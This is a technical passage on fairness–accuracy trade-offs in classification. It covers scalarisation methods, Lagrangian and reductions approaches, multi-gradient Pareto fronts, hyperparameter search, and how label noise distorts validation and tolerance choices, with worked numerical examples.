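*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that methods which trace a Pareto front by training models can't guarantee that those models are optimal among all possible classifiers, so an untried classifier may dominate all of them. *FairPOT* (2025) points out that some researchers instead apply "Pareto optimal" to the groups, meaning that no group's results can improve without making another group's worse.

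### What a weighted sum misses

The simplest way to combine two objectives is scalarisation by a weighted sum, which minimises $w\cdot\text{error}+(1-w)\cdot\text{violation}$. For the three models, any $w$ below 0.64 gives model C and any $w$ above 0.64 gives model A. No weight gives model B, so raising $w$ gradually switches the choice from one extreme to the other without reaching a compromise.

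A weighted sum can only find models on the lower-left edge of the convex hull when violation is plotted against error. Model B is not on that edge because it lies above the straight line from model A to model C. At B's error of 0.16, the line passes through a violation of 0.092, but B's violation is 0.12.

Chebyshev scalarisation avoids this. It measures how far each model falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best error and the best violation seen anywhere, and minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

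$$\max\big\{\,w_1(\text{error}-0.10),\ w_2(\text{violation}-0.02)\,\big\}$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, model B wins:

| | Weighted sum, $w=0.6$ | Weighted sum, $w=0.7$ | Chebyshev, 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
| Model B | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| Model C | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.060 |

Whether model B is worth finding depends on whether decisions may be random. If they may, using model A for a randomly chosen 40% of people and model C for the other 60% would give an error of 0.16 and a violation of at most 0.092, which beats model B. Mixing fills the gaps between models, and once the set of attainable combinations is convex, every point on its front minimises some weighted sum. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the set it studies is convex. Logistic regression with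 a convex fairness penalty has the same property. Neural networks don't, and *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that a weighted sum may then serve only one of the objectives.

### Constraints and the price of parity

Minimising error subject to a cap on the violation also reaches model B, since it has the lowest error of the models with a violation of 0.12 or less. Solvers usually turn the cap $\delta$ into a Lagrangian:

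$$L(f,\lambda)=\text{error}(f)+\lambda\,\big(\text{violation}(f)-\delta\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The user sets $\delta$, and training finds the weight, the multiplier $\lambda$, by alternating between two steps. It fits the model for the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the violation is above $\delta$ or lowers it, but never below zero, if the violation is below $\delta$.

The value at which $\lambda$ settles is the extra error per unit of violation removed. In the previous section's example with five types of people, the most accurate classifier flags 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Flagging the ten people in group B who have a 45% chance of being positive closes the first 20 points of that gap with the least added error. This adds one point of error, so $\lambda=0.05$. Closing the last 20 points means no longer flagging ten people in group A who have a 60% chance of being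 positive, which adds two points of error, so $\lambda=0.10$.

Label noise changes how much error each step seems to add. If the records miss 30% of group B's positives, the ten people in group B seem to have a 31.5% chance of being positive, and flagging them seems to add 3.7 points of error. The error added per point of gap closed then appears to be 0.185 instead of 0.05. This also changes the order of the steps, so a trainer who tolerates a gap of 20 points would turn away the ten people in group A, although flagging the ten in group B adds half as many real errors.

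### Reductions to ordinary classification

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to run this scheme with any learner that accepts weighted examples. With $\lambda=0.08$ in the same example, every person flagged in group A, which has the higher rate, adds 0.16 to the objective, and every person flagged in group B subtracts 0.16. (The figure is $\lambda$ divided by the group's share of the population, one half.) The learner can take these charges into account through the weights alone:

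| | Weight if recorded positive | Weight if recorded negative | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Group B | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The fairness problem becomes a series of weighted classification problems, one for each value of $\lambda$, and the solver does not have to differentiate the fairness violation. Wang and colleagues used such a solver for their noise-corrected constraints.

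The final classifier is randomized. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points. Just below $\lambda=0.10$ the best classifier has a gap of 20 points, and just above it the gap is zero, so no single classifier in the series has a gap of exactly 10 points. Using each classifier for a randomly chosen half of the people gives that gap. A lender may find this hard to justify to two identical applicants who get different answers. The method also needs each person's group during training, and Agarwal and colleagues leave trade-offs among several fairness definitions as an open problem.

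### Following two gradients at once

Multi-gradient methods set the weights from the gradients instead of fixing them in advance. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its loss is $(4,1)$ and the gradient of its violation is $(-1,1)$. The gradients conflict because their inner product is $-3$. A step of size 0.01 against their average, $(1.5,1)$, lowers the loss by about 0.07 but raises the violation by 0.005.

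The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

$$0.2\,(4,1)+0.8\,(-1,1)=(0,1)$$

A step of 0.01 against this common descent vector lowers the loss and the violation by 0.01 each. The algorithm stops when the shortest vector is zero, which happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and no small step can improve both objectives. Du and colleagues call such a model Pareto stationary. With neural networks, a Pareto stationary model may still be poor, just as ordinary training can stop at a poor local minimum.

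MGDA doesn't require the trainer to set weights, but the units chosen for each objective act as weights. The common descent vector lowers both objectives at the same rate in those units. If the trainer records the violation in percentage points instead of fractions, the loss falls a hundred times as fast as the violation, with both measured in the original units.

Liu and Vicente, in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, built a whole Pareto front this way, using gradients from random batches of data. Their method starts with five random models and runs several short training sequences from each. The sequences produce different models because the batches are random. The method then deletes every dominated model and repeats, until it has 1,500 models or any sequence has run for 1,000 steps. The user then compares the remaining models and picks one.

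Liu and Vicente compared their method with repeated constrained training at a range of tolerances, on 20 synthetic datasets of 2,000 records each. Between 70% and 80% of the models from constrained training were dominated. After they removed these, the rest were slightly better than the models from their own method, but were less evenly spread and took more computation. The fairness objective is the squared covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score, a substitute for demographic parity. It uses no labels, so label noise can distort only the accuracy side of the Pareto front.

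Random batches are a bigger problem for measures that condition on the label. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the records and a fifth of its members are positive. A batch of 256 then contains about one of the group's positives on average, and more than a third of batches contain none, so those batches give no estimate of the group's TPR.

### Preference-controlled fronts

Du and colleagues address this problem by averaging gradients over successive batches, so that a group missing from one batch still affects the update. They also ignore the gradients of small parameters, because these gradients add noise to the inner products. The user sets a target ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss. If the current ratio is too far from the target, the method trains only on whichever loss is too high. Once the ratio is close, the method reduces both losses and the remaining distance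 from the target at the same time.

The experiments covered toxic comments, with race as the sensitive attribute, and biographies in five medical occupations, with gender. "Fairness" here is a sum over groups, in which each group adds its TPR and FPR distances from the overall rates. These are the results for toxic comments, as accuracy in per cent and then the violation, where the top row favours accuracy most:

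| Fairness loss : classification loss | Weighted sum | Du and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 74.83 / 7.40 | 73.20 / 7.86 |
| 3 : 2 | 74.42 / 6.70 | 72.53 / 5.28 |
| 1 : 1 | 74.35 / 5.86 | 72.09 / 3.47 |
| 2 : 3 | 74.20 / 5.13 | 71.39 / 2.81 |
| 1 : 2 | 74.05 / 5.14 | 70.78 / 2.58 |
| 1 : 3 | 50.80 / 0.11 | 69.80 / 2.55 |

As in the three-model example, the weighted sum jumps from a model with a violation of about 5 to one that guesses, while the new method finds models in between. But at violations above 5, the weighted sum is better, and its model at 2 : 3 dominates two of the new method's models.

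On the biographies, the weighted sum at 1 : 3 reached an accuracy of 90.6% with a violation of 7.4. The new method's accuracy ranged from 75.8% to 88.0%, and only the two settings that favoured fairness most had a smaller violation. Du and colleagues nevertheless report a much higher hypervolume for their method on both datasets (0.73 against 0.53, and 0.54 against 0.29). Hypervolume is the area that a set of models dominates, up to a chosen worst point, and they chose a worst point that favours fairness.

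A preference of 1:3 is closer to a weight than to a tolerance, because a user can state it without knowing what violation it will produce.

### Choosing group weights by a fairness metric

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, work with the other kind of front, the one between groups. They trained logistic regressions with a fairness penalty on US census data and found that the results lay well off that front, so one group's loss could have been lower at no cost to the other's. Their remedy, BADR, has two levels:

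$$\min_{\lambda}\ \text{Unfairness}(f_\lambda)\quad\text{where}\quad f_\lambda\ \text{minimises}\ \sum_z\lambda_z\,\text{Loss}_z(f)$$

The lower level trains on a weighted sum of the groups' average losses, with weights that add up to 1, which keeps the model on the Pareto front. The upper level adjusts the weights to minimize the chosen unfairness measure.

Across 102 census datasets, BADR averaged 76.3% accuracy and 0.295 unfairness, compared with 76.4% and 0.343 for equal group weights. Unfairness was measured by individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions, so these figures can't be compared with a TPR gap. In regression tasks, where the measure was demographic parity, unfairness fell from 1.10 to 0.87 and prediction error rose by about 2%.

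With two groups, the upper level of BADR can adjust only one number, the groups' relative weight, which limits what it can fix. If a model is flexible enough to fit each group separately, the group losses don't conflict, so every weighting gives the same model. In a less flexible model, group weights could correct one effect of label noise. Errors on a group with 30% symmetric noise count only 40% as much as they should, and multiplying that group's weight by 2.5 restores the balance. But the upper level would find that weight only if it measured unfairness on clean labels.

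### Set-valued objectives for biased data

*Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente, 2026) replaces the average loss with a range from the mean of the smallest losses to the mean of the largest. If ten people have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, and each mean covers a fifth of them, the range is 0.1 to 1.6. Doing the same for a fairness loss gives four objectives in total. The method builds a Pareto front over them and picks a "knee", a point where improving one objective slightly would make another much worse.

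They use "biased" data to mean test sets whose share of positives differs from that in training. On Adult and German credit, the new models' loss varied less across 30 test sets than the loss of ordinary training. But they measured the ordinary model by its average loss and the new model by its own mixture of the two tails, so the results aren't directly comparable. A further experiment on Adult divided the variance of the fairness loss, again the squared covariance, by accuracy. The four-objective model scored best, an ordinary knee between accuracy and fairness came second, and training without fairness came last. That score rewards a fairness violation that varies little, even if the violation is large.

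Label noise would affect the two tails differently. A mislabelled record usually has a high loss, so label errors gather in the upper tail, and lowering the loss there pushes the model to fit them. The lower tail resembles the trimmed loss described earlier, which drops the records most likely to be mislabelled. Giovannelli and colleagues didn't corrupt any labels, so it is unknown how the two effects balance.

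| | What "fairness" means | Do recorded labels enter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Vicente | squared covariance of group and score | no |
| Du and colleagues | sum of TPR and FPR distances from the overall rates | yes |
| Tanji and colleagues | a metric of the user's choice, optimised over group losses | yes, through the group losses |
| Giovannelli and colleagues | squared covariance of group and score | no |

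### Searching over performance and fairness together

A trainer can also keep the training method unchanged and search over its settings, such as the type of model or the strength of regularisation, scoring each result on both objectives. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapts three standard search methods to do this: random search, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator and Hyperband. Cruz and colleagues tested the adapted methods on a real fraud-detection problem and on public datasets. On average, the models they found had 111% better fairness and 6% lower performance than those found by a search that ignored fairness. Both figures are relative changes, so we can't tell from them how much unfairness remained.

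The type of model also mattered a lot in the search. On the fraud data, models from LightGBM, an ordinary decision-tree method, dominated those from a reductions solver like the one above. On Adult, plain neural networks dominated the reductions solver's models.

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, suggest that such searches work because stronger regularisation tends to go with less biased models. Regularisation pulls everyone's scores towards the same value, which shrinks all differences between scores, including the gap between groups. At the extreme, the model gives everyone the same answer. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) therefore warns against choosing the penalty weight by fairness alone. It tunes the ordinary settings first, then trains with a range of penalty weights and compares both accuracy and fairness on validation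 data.

Adding the two objectives with equal weights favors the one that varies over a wider range. On Adult, always predicting the lower income is right for 76% of people, and an ordinary classifier is right for about 85%. The classifier gains only about 9 points of accuracy over the constant prediction, while its demographic parity violation is about 18 points. Under "accuracy minus violation", the constant prediction therefore scores 0.76 and the classifier 0.67. If the Matthews correlation coefficient replaces accuracy, an ordinary network scores much higher than the constant prediction, because its coefficient is 0.58 and the constant prediction's is 0. The Fair Transition Loss chose its four rates with equal-weight scores of both kinds, which is one reason the chosen rates varied so much.

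The definition of the violation can also change which model scores higher. Suppose the score is accuracy minus violation, and the violation is the gap between two groups of equal size. A model with an accuracy of 0.85 and a violation of 0.10 scores 0.75, while one with 0.82 and 0.06 scores 0.76. Measuring each group against the whole population, as Roh and colleagues do, halves both violations, and the first model then scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.79. Rescaling each objective by the range seen during the search doesn't solve the problem, since the result then depends on the worst model the search tried. It is clearer to state the trade-off directly, for instance that reducing the violation by two points counts as much as gaining one point of accuracy.

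### When the tuning score comes from noisy labels

All of these methods rank models by scores on held-out data, and the held-out labels usually come from the same faulty records as the training labels. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of either leaving the settings at their defaults, which gives poor results, or tuning them on true labels that a real user wouldn't have. Their benchmark selects settings using only noisy crowd labels, but it concerns predictive performance, not fairness.

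Adding fairness makes the problem worse. In the 18-point example, where 30% of group B's labels are wrong, Model 1 is more accurate than Model 2 on both the clean labels (0.80 against 0.71) and the recorded ones (0.71 against 0.62). But the 18-point violation, which belongs to Model 2 on the clean labels, appears in Model 1 on the recorded ones. A search that maximises accuracy minus violation on the recorded labels therefore chooses Model 2, by 0.62 to 0.53, although Model 1 scores higher on the clean labels, by 0.80 to 0.53. A larger validation set with the same label noise would only make the search choose Model 2 more reliably.

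No study seems to have compared remedies for this, but their costs can be worked out.

The validation score can correct for label noise by using the inverted TPR and FPR formulas from the section on known noise rates, but the corrected metrics are less precise. Even with the true noise rates, the corrected TPR of group B needs between six and seven times as many records to be as precise as one computed from clean labels. Wrong noise rates also bias it.

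**Collecting a clean validation set.** This needs no assumption about how the errors arose, but it takes more labels than researchers usually collect. To detect a gap between TPRs of 0.80 and 0.75 four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of clean positives in each group must be

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

Only about 11% of the women in Adult are high earners, so finding 1,090 of them requires checking about 9,900 women, or about nine in ten of those in the dataset. FR-Train's clean set was 5% of its training data, which on a dataset the size of COMPAS would be about 330 people, positives and negatives together. With 100 clean positives per group, the measured gap has a standard error of 6 points, so a 5-point gap can't be reliably distinguished from zero.

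At FR-Train's price of up to 33 cents a person, crowd labels for the 9,900 women would cost up to about $3,300, but FR-Train's workers were guessing. Comparing two models on the same people takes fewer labels than auditing one model, because only the people on whom the models disagree affect the comparison.

**Sweeping over assumed noise rates.** Instead of estimating the noise precisely, the trainer can compute the corrected score for a range of rates and see where the ranking changes:

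| Assumed noise in group B | Corrected TPR, group B | Score of Model 1 | Score of Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Model 2 is better than Model 1 if the noise rate is below about 14%, and worse if it is above. The trainer therefore only needs to know whether the noise rate is above or below that threshold, which is much easier to determine than the size of the TPR gap. Rechecking 50 random records from group B would probably be enough. If 15 of them were wrong, the noise rate would lie roughly between 17% and 43%, and Model 1 would be the better choice. The 50 clean labels are more useful here for estimating the noise rate than as a validation set.

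Correcting scores for assumed noise rates removes the need for a clean validation set only if label errors are random within each group and class. Otherwise, the corrected scores can be wrong at every assumed rate, and only a clean validation set can reveal the problem.

The sweep also doesn't determine which model to choose when no labels can be rechecked. Both models have the same worst score over the range, 0.53. One way to break the tie is to compare regret, the most a trainer could lose by picking a model when the other is better, which is 0.09 for Model 1 and 0.27 for Model 2.

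### Choosing and reporting an operating point

Tolerances are often arbitrary. Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, say this of the 0.06 used in an earlier study of German credit, and Wang and colleagues used 0.02 and 0.05 in their experiments without a reason that would apply to other problems. A tolerance is easier to judge as a number of people. With 111 heart attacks among the Edinburgh women, a TPR gap of 5 points means five or six more missed cases. The tolerance should also be large enough to check. Confirming a gap of 2 points takes about 6,500 clean positives in each group, so most datasets are too small to confirm that a model trained with $\delta=0.02$ meets that tolerance.

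Searching over many models tends to make the selected model's measured violation smaller than its true violation. Suppose a search tries 100 models, each with a true gap of 5 points, on a validation set whose standard error is 6 points. If the measurement errors were independent, about nine of the models would have a measured gap below 1 point, and the search would pick one of those. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) tunes its settings on separate datasets because each reuse of a validation set gives a model another chance to pass by luck.

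Violations also vary with the random seed. If five training runs have violations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, the average of 0.04 meets a tolerance of 0.05, but two of the five models exceed it, and a hospital would install only one model. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) uses a sounder procedure. For each target, it tries every setting with five seeds and keeps the setting with the best validation accuracy among those that meet the constraint. It then trains 20 new models with that setting and reports accuracy and constraint satisfaction for each.

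*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also resamples the data, which gives a joint distribution of accuracy and fairness for each method. It suggests scoring the results with an asymmetric loss, because a model may be fairer than required but not less fair. With penalties of 0.9 per unit above the tolerance and 0.1 per unit below it, a fairness violation of 0.07 against a tolerance of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.018, and a violation of 0.03 gives a loss of 0.002. The candidate methods are then ranked by their average loss over the resamples. If the labels are noisy, their errors carry over into the ranking, because resampling repeats them.

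Engineers can compute the Pareto front, but they shouldn't decide alone how many missed diagnoses in one group are worth a given number of false alarms in another. That judgment belongs to those accountable for the decisions: the hospital or lender, its regulator, and the people the model classifies. Liu and Vicente argue for showing decision-makers the whole front, because setting a tolerance in advance requires knowledge they rarely have.

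Someone who sees the options first can pick a definition of fairness because it doesn't reduce accuracy. When Chowdhry and colleagues trained models on German credit under six definitions, accuracy conflicted with only some of them. The decision-makers should choose the definition before the engineers compute the Pareto front, and they need to know which labels the definition depends on.
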